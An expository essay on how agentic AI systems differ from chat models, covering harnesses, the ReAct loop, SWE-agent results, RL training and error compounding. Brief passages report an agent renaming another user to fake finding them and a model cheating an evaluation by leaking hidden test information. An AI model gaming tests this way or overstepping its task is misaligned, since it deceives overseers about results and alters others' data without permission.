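# Agentic AI and chat-style language models: acting in a loop, running experiments and writing tools

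## What a chat-style model does, and what is added to it

A chat-style model is a language model that people use only to answer messages. After each answer, it does nothing until somebody writes again. An agentic AI system, or agent, is a language model together with software that lets it choose actions, see their results and continue towards a goal. The same language model can serve in both roles, depending on the software around it and how much its users let it do on its own.

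Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a longer learning-rate warm-up lowers a small model's loss. *Loss* measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The *learning rate* sets how much training adjusts the model at each step. Warm-up means increasing the learning rate at the beginning of training, as *Why Do We Need Warm-up?* (Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi, 2025) explains. A chat-style model responds to the question with advice, while an agent with access to the right computer edits the configuration, starts the training run, waits, reads the loss and decides what to try next.

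### One token at a time

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, gives the example of "unbelievable", which splits into "un", "believ" and "able". Developers fix the list of possible tokens before training begins. Given any sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token on that list, namely the probability that it comes next:

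Pr(xᵢ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁)

A program then uses these probabilities to pick one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as left-to-right generation, in which each new token becomes part of the context for the next. Generation stops when the model produces a special end marker or the program reaches a length limit. An answer of several hundred words takes several hundred passes through the model, and the output is only text.

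The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pre-training, the model starts with random parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and works through a vast collection of documents, mostly from the internet. At each position, the training program compares the model's prediction with the token that came next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, averaged over the text. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes pre-training as minimising this loss. The loss on a single token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and about 3 if the model gave it one in twenty.

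After pre-training, a language model continues documents. It has little tendency to answer anyone, and may respond to a question with five more questions. Developers change this with a second round of training, called supervised fine-tuning. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes this as the same next-token training on a much smaller and better dataset. According to OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT (2022), people wrote the conversations for its dataset, playing both the user and the assistant. In a further stage, trainers ranked alternative answers from best to worst, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict the rankings. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the chat model towards answers that scored well.

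That recipe rewards answers that please a judge who reads them. OpenAI said in the same post that this reinforcement learning had "no source of truth", and that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers. A well-phrased paragraph of advice on the warm-up question would have scored well whether or not a longer warm-up helps.

### The transcript as working memory

A trained model can draw an answer from two sources. The first is what its parameters retained from the training text, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls parametric memory in *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. Chatting does not change these parameters. The second source is the *transcript*, which contains the instructions, the user's messages, the model's own earlier answers and anything else the software has given it.

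Between two answers the model retains nothing. The conversation seems continuous to the user because the software sends the whole of it again each time, with the new message at the end. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a page for developers, describes each request as "independent and stateless". Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* likewise has developers send the full history with every request, and it adds a detail that makes the point rather well: the earlier answers in that history need not come from Claude at all. A developer can make them up. The model continues from them anyway, having no other record to compare them with. (A newer feature, still in beta, lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation, which saves the developer the re-sending.)

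The transcript must fit within the *context window*, the amount of text the model can take into account at once. These windows have grown much larger. When OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) came out, the standard version of GPT-3.5, one of the company's main models, held 4,000 tokens, and a new version held 16,000, or about 20 pages. Anthropic's current models hold up to a million tokens, which the company estimates is roughly three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

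Anthropic's *Context windows* warns, however, of "context rot", a decline in accuracy and recall as the number of tokens in the window grows. When a conversation approaches the window's limit, many products have the model summarise it and continue from the summary, which may lose details. Product features called "memory" use the same mechanism. The model writes a note during one conversation, and the software inserts it at the start of the next.

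### What chat alone leaves out

A chat-style model can give sensible advice about learning-rate warm-up from its training alone. It would probably offer the usual rule, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives for pre-training: warm-up typically lasts 1–5% of total steps, with the learning rate rising linearly to its peak.

This rule is badly off for some small models. In *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, Topollai and Choromanska (2026) trained many small language models with different peak learning rates and warm-up lengths, keeping the rate constant after the warm-up. For runs of 128,000 steps, the rule gives a warm-up of 1,280 to 6,400 steps, but the best runs they found used 30,000 to 50,000. This was true at three model sizes from 60 million to 350 million parameters. With a low peak rate, though, little or no warm-up could be enough. They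 also compared two runs in which the one with the longer warm-up was behind early in training and ahead later. The best warm-up length for a particular small model therefore depends on its peak learning rate and the length of the run, and the surest way to find it is to test it by training the model.

A model used only for chat can write a training script, but it has no direct access to the results. If the script crashes, the model gets the error message only when the user pastes it into the conversation. The user can spend hours copying code and error messages back and forth by hand, which an agent's software does automatically.

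The model also cannot act between messages, because no computation runs on the user's behalf after it produces the end marker. If the training run finishes at three in the morning, the result sits in a file until somebody reports it to the model.

A chat-style model cannot tell from the text alone whether a reply came after three seconds or three weeks, unless something in the transcript gives the date. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, measured how this affects models' decisions about looking things up. They built 1,864 conversations across 76 scenarios, from archival records that hardly ever change to stock markets that change within seconds, and varied the delay before the user's last question. Human annotators judged whether the assistant should check again or answer from what it already had. Without timestamps, the models agreed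 with the annotators about as well as random guessing, which scores 50% on the scale used. With a timestamp on every message, the best model still scored below 65%.

Those were 2025 models, and Cheng and colleagues found that training aimed at the problem could help, so current models may well do better. But someone still has to supply the time as text. In one version of the test in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), pairs of agents negotiated over a job offer against a deadline and received the remaining time as text at each turn.

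### Tools, a harness, an environment and permission to continue

A chat-style model can act by writing a *tool call*, a structured request for the surrounding software to run a named function or command. In an example from OpenAI's 2023 announcement, a developer describes a function that fetches the current weather for a given city. When a user asks about Boston, the model outputs the function's name and the argument "Boston" in JSON, a rigid text format that ordinary programs can read, instead of answering in prose. The model has only written the request at this point. The programmer and blogger Willison (2023) noted that the developer's own code executes the function and passes the result back to the model.

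The *harness*, which some sources call a "scaffold", is the software around the model that carries out its requested actions, returns the results and determines when to stop. Liu gives the popular formula "agent = model + harness". Anthropic's documentation, as summarised in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), describes the coding agent Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. A harness also selects what goes into the transcript, stores files and notes, and recovers from failures. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes all of this in its definition. It treats a one-shot answer as the degenerate case of an agent, with a single call to the model and no external action.

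An agent also needs an *environment*, which is whatever it acts on and observes, such as a computer, a website or a laboratory. In the warm-up example, this is the machine that holds the configuration file, the training program and its log. Actions do not always work as planned, and much of the reason for using an agent is that it can adjust when they don't. Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming* gives the example of a travel agent program that finds the best flight fully booked and has to try another airline.

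The last addition is permission to continue without a new message from the user. Plain chat software returns control to the user after every answer, whereas an agent's harness passes the result of each action back to the model, which then produces the next action, until the system meets the goal or stops without meeting it. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, writes that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", though other definitions remain in use. Users can also give only partial permission. In 2023, OpenAI advised developers to have the user confirm any action with real-world impact, such as sending an email or making a purchase.

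With these additions, the agent can investigate the warm-up question by experiment. It makes a tool call to open the configuration file, and the harness returns the contents, including a warm-up of, say, 1,000 steps. The agent requests one training run with the file unchanged and another with the warm-up set to 5,000 steps and everything else the same. The runs take some hours, during which the model need not produce anything. The agent then requests the last lines of both logs. Suppose the loss is 3.31 with the short warm-up and 3.28 with the long one. Based on these results, which did not exist when the user asked the question, the agent might report the difference and stop, or it might try 20,000 steps to see whether the loss keeps falling.

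The full record of such a run, including the actions, the observations and the model's text between them, is called a *trajectory*. Like the transcript in a chat, it is the model's only working memory. A few long log files can take up much of the context window.

A change of harness can matter a lot even when the model stays nearly the same. Liu reports that GPT-5.5 Pro, in its ordinary web interface, gave a wrong proof for a problem about algebraic groups, while GPT-5.5 found a correct one in 44 minutes inside a harness called Rethlas. In Rethlas, one agent writes a proof and another checks it without seeing how the first arrived at it, and they repeat this until the checker finds no errors or gaps. This is only an illustration, because Liu works on these systems and selected the cases, and the two versions of GPT-5.5 differ.

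### From chat products to coding agents

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, according to CREST's *ChatGPT*, and at launch it only conversed. On 13 June 2023 OpenAI introduced structured tool calls with versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 that had extra training to detect when a function was needed and to write the call correctly. In October 2024 Anthropic began publicly testing a feature that let Claude move a cursor and click buttons based on screenshots. Scientific American described agents available around that time as mostly limited to monotonous work, such as writing code or filing expense reports.

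Coding agents came into wide use in 2025. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both came out that year, and *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) describes them as harnesses that give a language model access to files, a command line and web search. In July 2025 OpenAI also added an agent to ChatGPT, called "ChatGPT agent", that could open a web browser and operate web pages.

Readers can learn very little from a brand name about whether a product is a chat-style model or an agent. Liu counts the ordinary chat interfaces of ChatGPT and Claude as harnesses because they come with web search, code execution and memory. Anthropic offers developers direct access to its Claude models, for those who want to write their own loop, and a ready-made harness for long tasks. Someone who types the warm-up question into a chat product today might get an answer from the model's parameters, from web pages,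 or from a small test that the product ran on the spot. The product acts as a chat-style model, as the term is used here, only in the first case, and it can act as an agent when its tools are switched on.

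## What counts as an agentic system

Researchers have long struggled to define "agent". Willison quotes a 1994 complaint that the question embarrasses people who build agents, much as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses the rest of the AI field. He once collected 211 definitions on Twitter and used Google's Gemini model to sort them into 13 groups. In January 2026, Singapore released a governance framework for agentic AI, which appears to be the only formal one of its kind, according to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026). The framework also acknowledges that there is "no consensus on what defines an agent".

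Some definitions give a yes-or-no answer, while others treat agency as a matter of degree. The definitions give different results even for ordinary products, such as a chatbot that searches the web.

### Yes-or-no definitions

The classical definition comes from a textbook that first appeared in 1995, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Russell and Norvig, in its chapter *Intelligent Agents*, define an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment" with sensors and changing it with actuators, such as hands or motors. They call everything the agent has perceived so far its *percept sequence*. A function from percept sequences to actions then describes its behaviour completely, which Roli, in *Intelligent agents*, a set of slides based on the book, writes as

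f : P* → A

Here P* is the set of all possible percept sequences and A is the set of actions. For a simple vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, the function could be "suck if this square is dirty, otherwise move to the other one". For a language model in a loop, the percept sequence is roughly the transcript.

Almost anything with an input and an output fits this definition. Russell and Norvig accept that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that displays "4" after perceiving "2 + 2 =", though this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. They say the notion of an agent is a "tool for analyzing systems", not a way to divide the world into agents and everything else.

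Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, define an autonomous agent as a system within an environment that senses the environment and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, so as to affect what it senses in the future. The agenda can come from a designer. A payroll program does not meet this definition because its output does not normally affect what it reads next, and because it runs once and then does nothing until somebody calls it again. Franklin and Graesser also require that the agent not need anyone else to supply its input or interpret its output.

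In Willison's definition, quoted earlier, an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The definition covers only systems built on language models. By "to achieve a goal" he means that the loop has a stopping condition. He deliberately leaves out who sets the goal, since one model can set it for another. He does not list memory as a separate requirement because the transcript already provides short-term memory.

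Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, distinguishes workflows from agents by who decides the next step. In a *workflow*, models and tools follow "predefined code paths" that a programmer wrote, while in an agent, the model directs its own process and decides which tools to use. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, a 2025 paper, gives an example of an agent choosing a step that no programmer would have written into a workflow. The agent could not find a particular user in a simulated workplace, so it renamed another user to the name it was looking for.

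The boundary between workflows and agents is not sharp. In one of Anthropic's workflow patterns, one model produces an answer and another criticises it, in a loop. When developers use this pattern for research, the critic also decides whether further searches are worthwhile, which is surely a choice about the next step. *What is an agent?*, from LangChain, a company that sells tools for building such systems, defines an agent as a system that uses a language model to decide an application's control flow, meaning which step comes next. This definition also leaves the boundary unclear, because it includes a model that only sends each request down one of two paths, which few people would call an agent.

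Anthropic does not keep to one definition either. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts any AI system equipped with tools that let it take actions as an agent. This definition does not mention a loop because Anthropic often cannot tell whether there was one. When outside developers use Claude through their own software, the company sees individual tool calls but cannot reliably link them into sessions.

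### Agency as a matter of degree

Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper OpenAI published in 2023, saw no clear line between agents and systems such as GPT-4. They proposed to measure "agenticness", or how far a system can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments" while people supervise it only a little. It has four components:

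- *Goal complexity* is how hard the goal would be for a human, and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve. A system that answers questions about law and programming has more of it than one that only labels each question as "law" or "programming".
- *Environmental complexity* covers such things as the number of domains and people involved, the length of time and the use of outside tools. An expert player of every board game has more of it than an expert player of chess alone.
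- *Adaptability* is how well the system reacts to novel or unexpected circumstances. Human customer-service staff have more of it than automated systems that follow rules.
- *Independent execution* is how reliably the system achieves its goals with limited human intervention. A car that drives itself under certain circumstances has more of it than an ordinary car.

Shavit and colleagues separate all this from consciousness, and also from how well a system performs on a given task.

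*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) reviews existing definitions and finds three clusters of factors that lead people to call a system more agentic. The first is the system's environment and goals. The second is the user's role, with systems counted as more agentic if they take instructions in ordinary language and need less supervision. These two overlap heavily with the OpenAI components. The third is system design, including tool use, planning and whether a language model determines the control flow.

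Including design in the definition matters when an agent performs poorly. A weak model that runs tools in a loop for an hour and accomplishes nothing still has the design of an agent, so Willison's definition covers it. But it would score very low on Shavit and colleagues' measure of agenticness, which is based on what a system can achieve.

The most detailed scales come from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. They compared seven definitions from computer science and chose four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5.

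*Autonomy* is the capacity to act without outside direction. At level A.0, the system can only do what its principal (the person or people directing it) dictates. At A.2, it can automate a range of tasks, but the principal must be ready to take over at any time. At A.3, it does most tasks alone but needs input for critical decisions, and at A.5, it needs no oversight.

*Efficacy* is the ability to change the environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel derive it from how much the system can change and whether its environment is simulated, "mediated" (the system affects the world only through people) or physical. A system with a constrained ability to act scores E.1 in a simulated environment, E.2 in a mediated one and E.3 in a physical one. Each step up in ability adds one level, to a maximum of E.5. A system that can only observe scores E.0 in all three environments.

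*Goal complexity* runs from pursuing a single goal directly (GC.1), through breaking a goal into subgoals (GC.3), to generating new goals without limit (GC.5). *Generality* runs from one task, such as a single game (G.1), to every cognitive task humans can do (G.5).

They applied the scales to four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
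| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

Claude with tools is only one level above the chat-only ChatGPT on three dimensions, and equal to it on generality. AlphaGo has the same autonomy level as Claude with tools, although it can only play Go. The levels are judgements, each explained in a few sentences, and the two language models are now old, but the levels still show differences that a single overall score would hide.

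The scales also have a minimum requirement for being an agent. According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, an entity is not an agent if it pursues no goal or cannot interact with and influence an environment. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) explicitly separates this minimum from the degree of agency. A system must have five elements, at least in partial form, to be an agent, and further elements determine its degree of agency.

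### Five test cases

The yes-or-no definitions give these answers for five simple cases:

| Case | Russell and Norvig | Willison | Anthropic's workflow/agent split |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thermostat | Agent | No (no language model) | Neither (no language model) |
| A chatbot that makes one web search | Agent | Only if it could have searched again | A single model call with a tool, so neither |
| A fixed chain of ten model calls | Agent | No | Workflow |
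| A coding agent that works for six hours | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| A person who pastes a chat model's commands into a terminal and the output back | Agent | Agent, if the person counts as the harness | Unclear: the model picks the steps, but the person can refuse |

A thermostat senses the temperature and switches the heating on or off, which changes the temperature it senses next. It therefore passes even the stricter test of Franklin and Graesser, who admit that "strange things sometimes happen at the extremes". Its ratings on the scales of degree are uneven. Its goal is trivial and it doesn't adapt to anything unexpected, but it runs for years without supervision. Its limited power over a physical environment would place it at E.3 for efficacy, the same level as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, though Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say their efficacy levels are only initial guidance and may need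 adjusting.

Russell and Norvig's definition makes a chatbot an agent even before it searches, since they count keystrokes as perception and displaying text on a screen as action. Under Willison's definition, a chatbot that searches once and then answers is an agent only if the model could have searched again had the results not been useful. In that case it was running in a loop that ended after one pass, whereas software that always runs exactly one search before the model answers has no loop. Two products could therefore produce identical trajectories even though only one is an agent, and telling them apart requires inspecting the harness.

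Anthropic's guide calls the fixed chain "prompt chaining". In one of its examples, a model writes an outline, checks it against certain criteria and then writes the document. A chain is not an agent, however many calls it contains, because the programmer set their order beforehand. Anthropic uses "agentic systems" for both workflows and agents, so the chain is an agentic system but not an agent. It resembles a dung beetle that Russell and Norvig describe. The beetle fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest, and if somebody takes the ball away, it still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. A chain likewise proceeds to the seventh call after the sixth has produced nonsense, unless the programmer foresaw the problem and added a check. Russell and Norvig say that a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own percepts.

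Everyone counts the coding agent as agentic, but not because it runs for six hours, since a fixed chain could take that long too. Such long runs were also unusual until recently. Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and that the 99.9th percentile was a little over 45 minutes in early January 2026. For Shavit and colleagues and Kapoor and colleagues, who treat being agentic as a matter of degree, the same software with the same model becomes more agentic when the user stops approving every step. The table cannot show this distinction. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and those with around 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time.

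The hardest case is one where a person asks a chat model the warm-up question, copies its command into a terminal, pastes the output back and repeats this until the model has an answer. This setup has a goal, a tool and a loop, but the person does the harness's job. The model alone fails Franklin and Graesser's test, because somebody has to feed it input and use its output. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would call its environment mediated. On the OpenAI scale, the goal and environment are as complex as they would be for a coding agent, but independent execution is very low.

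What the person contributes also matters. Someone who pastes everything without reading it is only doing the manual work, but someone who refuses to run a command because it would delete the training logs is making some of the decisions.

### The model or the whole system

A program could replace the person, running the same commands and returning the same output. If the model receives identical text, it computes identical probabilities at every step. Its weights (also called parameters) have not changed, and the same weights may be answering ordinary chat messages elsewhere at the same time. Whatever made the setup an agent must therefore be outside the weights.

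Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly conclude that the profile of one underlying model "may vary hugely" with its environment and the tools that developers attach to it. Shavit and colleagues say, for example, that code execution helps with independent execution and web browsing helps with adaptability.

Anthropic's usage data offer some support. The 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, whereas better models alone would have produced a jump at each launch. Anthropic suggests that experienced users came to trust the product more and gave it more ambitious tasks, and that the product also improved. This is weak evidence, because the mix of users and tasks was changing at the same time.

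Some models' weights suit the loop better than others'. A model trained on long trajectories behaves differently there from one trained only to give single answers. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes one kind of training for the loop, in which the company puts Claude in ambiguous situations and reinforces pausing to ask instead of assuming. Claude checks in with users roughly twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. Anthropic presents this as a sign of the training's impact, but gives no comparison with a model that lacked the training. It also warns, in its own study of autonomy, that product features may affect how often Claude asks.

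I still expect the reply is right about behaviour, and it does not contradict the argument from identical weights. That argument is about whether a setup is an agent, while training affects what kind of agent it is and how well it performs. A test of an agent therefore measures a particular model in a particular harness, and changing either can change the result.

Some AI researchers doubt that the question has an objective answer. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel and colleagues argue that attributing agency to a system requires four arbitrary choices: where the system's boundary lies, which variables determine whether it causes its own actions, what counts as pursuing a goal, and what counts as adapting. In the terminal case, the agent writes text to a person if the boundary includes only the model, but types commands into a computer if the boundary also includes the person.

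*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. It instead proposes three ordered classes of information processing and attributes genuine agency only to systems capable of the highest. For practical purposes, one can leave this dispute open as long as one states the system's boundary, which people often fail to do. For example, Anthropic first defines an agent as "an AI model" on its page about trustworthy agents, then says that it consists of a model, a harness, tools and an environment.

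### A working definition

From here on, an agentic system is a language model together with its harness. The user and the environment are outside it. It must meet three conditions:

- *Chosen actions.* The model's output determines the next action, including whether to act again. A programmer may restrict the available actions but has not fixed their order.
- *Observed results.* The harness returns the result of each action to the model, which can use it in choosing the next one.
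- *Continuation across delays.* The system can wait for a result and then carry on without a new message from the user, whether the wait lasts two seconds or six hours.

These conditions concern what a system can do, so an agent that finishes after one action is still an agent. The condition about delays is stricter than Willison's definition. A harness that abandons any command that runs longer than ten minutes still meets his definition, because it runs tools in a loop, but a model using it could not answer the warm-up question if each training run took hours.

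The thermostat and the fixed chain do not meet the definition. The coding agent does, even if its user supervises it closely. The chatbot meets it only if its harness would let it search again and wait for slow results. The person at the terminal and the chat model together do an agent's work, but the model is still a chat-style model because it cannot continue without the person, for example when a training run finishes overnight.

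## The loop of action and observation

While an agent runs, its harness repeats a short cycle. Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) describe this cycle in *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* as "read, think, reply or call tools, repeat".

### One cycle

At the start, the harness puts the user's goal, some standing instructions and a description of each available tool into the transcript. It sends the transcript to the model, which returns text that usually includes a tool call. The harness executes the call, adds the model's text and the result to the transcript, and sends the longer transcript back to the model. In pseudocode:

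```
history = [instructions, tool descriptions, goal]
repeat:
    reply = model(history)
    append reply to history
    if reply contains no tool call:
        return reply
    result = execute(reply.tool_call)
    append result to history
until a limit on steps, tokens, time or money
```

Only the third line involves the language model. The rest is ordinary code. A run ends when the model replies without a tool call or when the harness reaches a limit.

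Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, an early and influential paper on such loops, write the same thing as a *policy*, a rule that gives a probability for each possible next action:

aₜ ~ π(aₜ | cₜ), where cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Here oₜ is the observation at step t, aₜ is the action and cₜ is the history so far. The policy π closely resembles Russell and Norvig's function from percept sequences to actions, except that the choice is partly random and the history includes the agent's own past actions. The model's weights don't change during a run, so π stays fixed and only the history grows.

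Yao and colleagues also let the model write *thoughts*, which they treat as another kind of action. A thought is text that doesn't change the environment or produce an observation. Its only effect is to lengthen the history, which can be useful because a plan written at step 1 is still there at step 20.

The following invented trajectory continues the warm-up example. The agent wants a comparison run with no warm-up at all.

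| Step | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start a 100-step training run with the warm-up set to 0 | Crash: division by zero, `schedule.py`, line 14 |
| 2 | Open `schedule.py` at line 14 | `return peak * step / warmup` |
| 3 | Insert a line before it that returns the peak rate if the warm-up is 0 | Edit refused: wrong indentation |
| 4 | Insert the line again, indented correctly | Edit applied |
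| 5 | Start the 100-step run again | Run complete, loss 7.9 |
| 6 | No tool call: report that the script now works and the full run can start | |

The agent could work out the cause of the crash from the error message, which included the file and line, whereas a chat-style model might have guessed it from a description. The agent also got a second attempt after its mistake at step 3.

Because action and observation strictly alternate, the model cannot take in anything new while it is writing or while a command runs. This matters little for fixing a script but a lot for a voice assistant or a program that monitors a server for faults. Yakushev and colleagues built a framework in which several copies of a model work at once and read each other's progress, though they say models cannot yet reliably set up such arrangements themselves. The next section covers the separate problems raised by commands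 that take hours.

### What the loop added to an unchanged model

Two early papers compared the same model with and without a loop. The results of *ReAct* were more mixed than its later fame suggests. Yao and colleagues used PaLM-540B, a large Google model, left its weights alone, and put a few worked examples in the prompt. On two sets of factual questions, the model could search Wikipedia, look up a phrase on a page, or finish with an answer. These are its scores in per cent:

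| Method | HotpotQA (questions that need two or more Wikipedia passages) | FEVER (claims to verify) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Reasoning in text, no tools | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Tools, no thoughts | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| Tools and thoughts (ReAct) | 27.4 | 60.9 |

The loop gained about four points on FEVER and lost a little on HotpotQA. The Wikipedia tool was deliberately weak, which may partly explain these results.

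ReAct changed the kinds of failure more than it changed the scores. Yao and colleagues read 50 correct and 50 incorrect HotpotQA trajectories each for ReAct and for the model reasoning without tools. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures without tools and none with ReAct. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, including runs in which the model kept repeating the same thought and action, and another 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful.

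ReAct became well known for its larger gains on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. Its success rates were 34 and 10 percentage points higher, respectively, than those of earlier systems, which had trained on a thousand or more tasks, while ReAct had one or two examples in its prompt. These results show that a general language model could run such a loop with hardly any preparation, but they don't isolate the loop's effect, because the earlier systems also acted step by step.

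Researchers also dispute the credit that Yao and colleagues gave to the thoughts. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that ReAct's performance on tasks such as ALFWorld came from how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the task. Trivial changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, affected the results. This challenges one explanation of the gains but doesn't show that observations are useless.

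*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) gives a cleaner comparison. The paper uses SWE-bench, which contains 2,294 real problems from 12 popular Python repositories. To solve a problem, the model has to change the code so that all of the problem's tests pass. Without a loop, a search program picked out the files that seemed most relevant and GPT-4 Turbo wrote its change in one attempt, which solved 1.31% of the problems. The same model solved 12.47% in SWE-agent, a harness that let it search, edit and run code repeatedly.

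The paper's introduction compares the 12.47% with an earlier best of 3.8%, but that score came from a different model, Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 Turbo's own score rose more than ninefold with no change to the model. Claude 3 Opus's score rose less, from 3.79% to 10.46%, in a harness that Yang and colleagues had developed with GPT-4 Turbo.

They also separated the loop from the quality of the harness, using a subset of 300 problems:

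| GPT-4 Turbo with | Solved | Average cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, files chosen by a search program | 2.67% | $0.13 |
| A loop with an ordinary command line | 11.00% | $1.46 |
| A loop with SWE-agent's own commands | 18.00% | $1.67 |

The plain loop accounts for more than half of the total gain. SWE-agent added modest features, such as a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time and an editor that rejects changes with syntax errors. The comparison does not fully isolate one cause, because the loop lets the model both test its code and find the right file if the search program missed it.

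By August 2025 the best scores on SWE-bench had reached about 75%, according to Aaron Staley's comment on the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* by tdo (2025). That figure is almost certainly for SWE-bench Verified, a smaller, human-checked version, so it isn't directly comparable with the 12.47%. Most of the rise since 2024 must come from better models, because both the plain loop and the improved commands were already available then. The basic design was still in use in June 2026, when METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, was using a harness it calls ReAct.

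### Training models for the loop

GPT-4 Turbo and PaLM-540B relied on instructions and examples in the prompt to follow the loop, but developers can also train a model to follow it. In an early example, Yao and colleagues collected 3,000 ReAct trajectories that ended in correct answers and trained smaller versions of PaLM to reproduce them. ReAct was the worst of their four methods when these smaller models were only prompted, but the best after training. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on ReAct trajectories did better than every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model.

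Training on finished trajectories teaches a model to imitate them. With reinforcement learning, the agent attempts the tasks itself, and training favours whatever worked. One round goes roughly as follows:

1. The training program gives the agent a task that has a *verifier*, a program that scores the result automatically. The task might be a repository with a bug, and the verifier a set of tests.
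2. The agent attempts the task several times, each time going through the whole loop. The attempts differ because the policy is partly random.
3. The verifier gives each attempt a reward R, for example 1 if all tests pass and 0 otherwise.
4. The training program adjusts the weights so that the actions in the better attempts become more likely, and those in the worse attempts less likely.

In the simplest version, the adjustment follows this gradient, where b is the average reward over the attempts at that task:

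∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | cₜ) · (R − b) ]

If two of eight attempts pass, b is 0.25. Every action in the two successful attempts then gets a weight of +0.75, and every action in the six failures gets −0.25. The sum covers only text the model wrote. Tool results are part of the history cₜ, but the model does not learn to predict them.

This method gives every action in an attempt the same weight. A pointless detour in a successful attempt gets the same +0.75 as the edit that fixed the bug. Over many attempts the weights on detours average out, because detours occur about as often in failures as in successes. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, so developers need tasks that the model solves only some of the time.

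The model can learn to recover from mistakes without being shown how. If it succeeds more often when it rereads the error message than when it repeats the failed command, training makes rereading more likely. The reward comes from running the code, whereas the chat training described earlier rewarded answers that pleased a reader.

A verifier can still miss cheating. METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model it had tested on its ReAct harness. In one task, the model made intermediate submissions containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests. Reinforcement learning would reward such behaviour whenever the verifier missed it. However, METR does not trace the cheating to training, and it believes that a test's prompts can also affect how often cheating occurs.

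It is hard to say how much of agents' progress comes from reinforcement learning. Yakushev and colleagues credit it together with tool use and the extra computation that models now use for each answer. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), researchers at METR compared 31 failed runs of the November 2023 version of GPT-4, which SWE-agent used, with 32 runs of a later model. They report that newer models were markedly better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating unsuccessful actions. Training on whole trajectories should produce this sort of change, but the two models differed in many other ways.

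### What ends long runs

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it catches and repairs nine in ten of its errors, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error, and the chance rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. With these repairs, the agent can take about 1,000 steps before its chance of success falls to 37%.

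Yang and colleagues found that in 51.7% of SWE-agent's runs with GPT-4 Turbo, the editor rejected at least one change because of an error such as wrong indentation. After a single failed edit, the chance of eventually making a successful one was 57.2%, and it fell as failed edits accumulated. If an agent repaired 57% of all its errors, its chance of completing the 100 steps would be about 65%.

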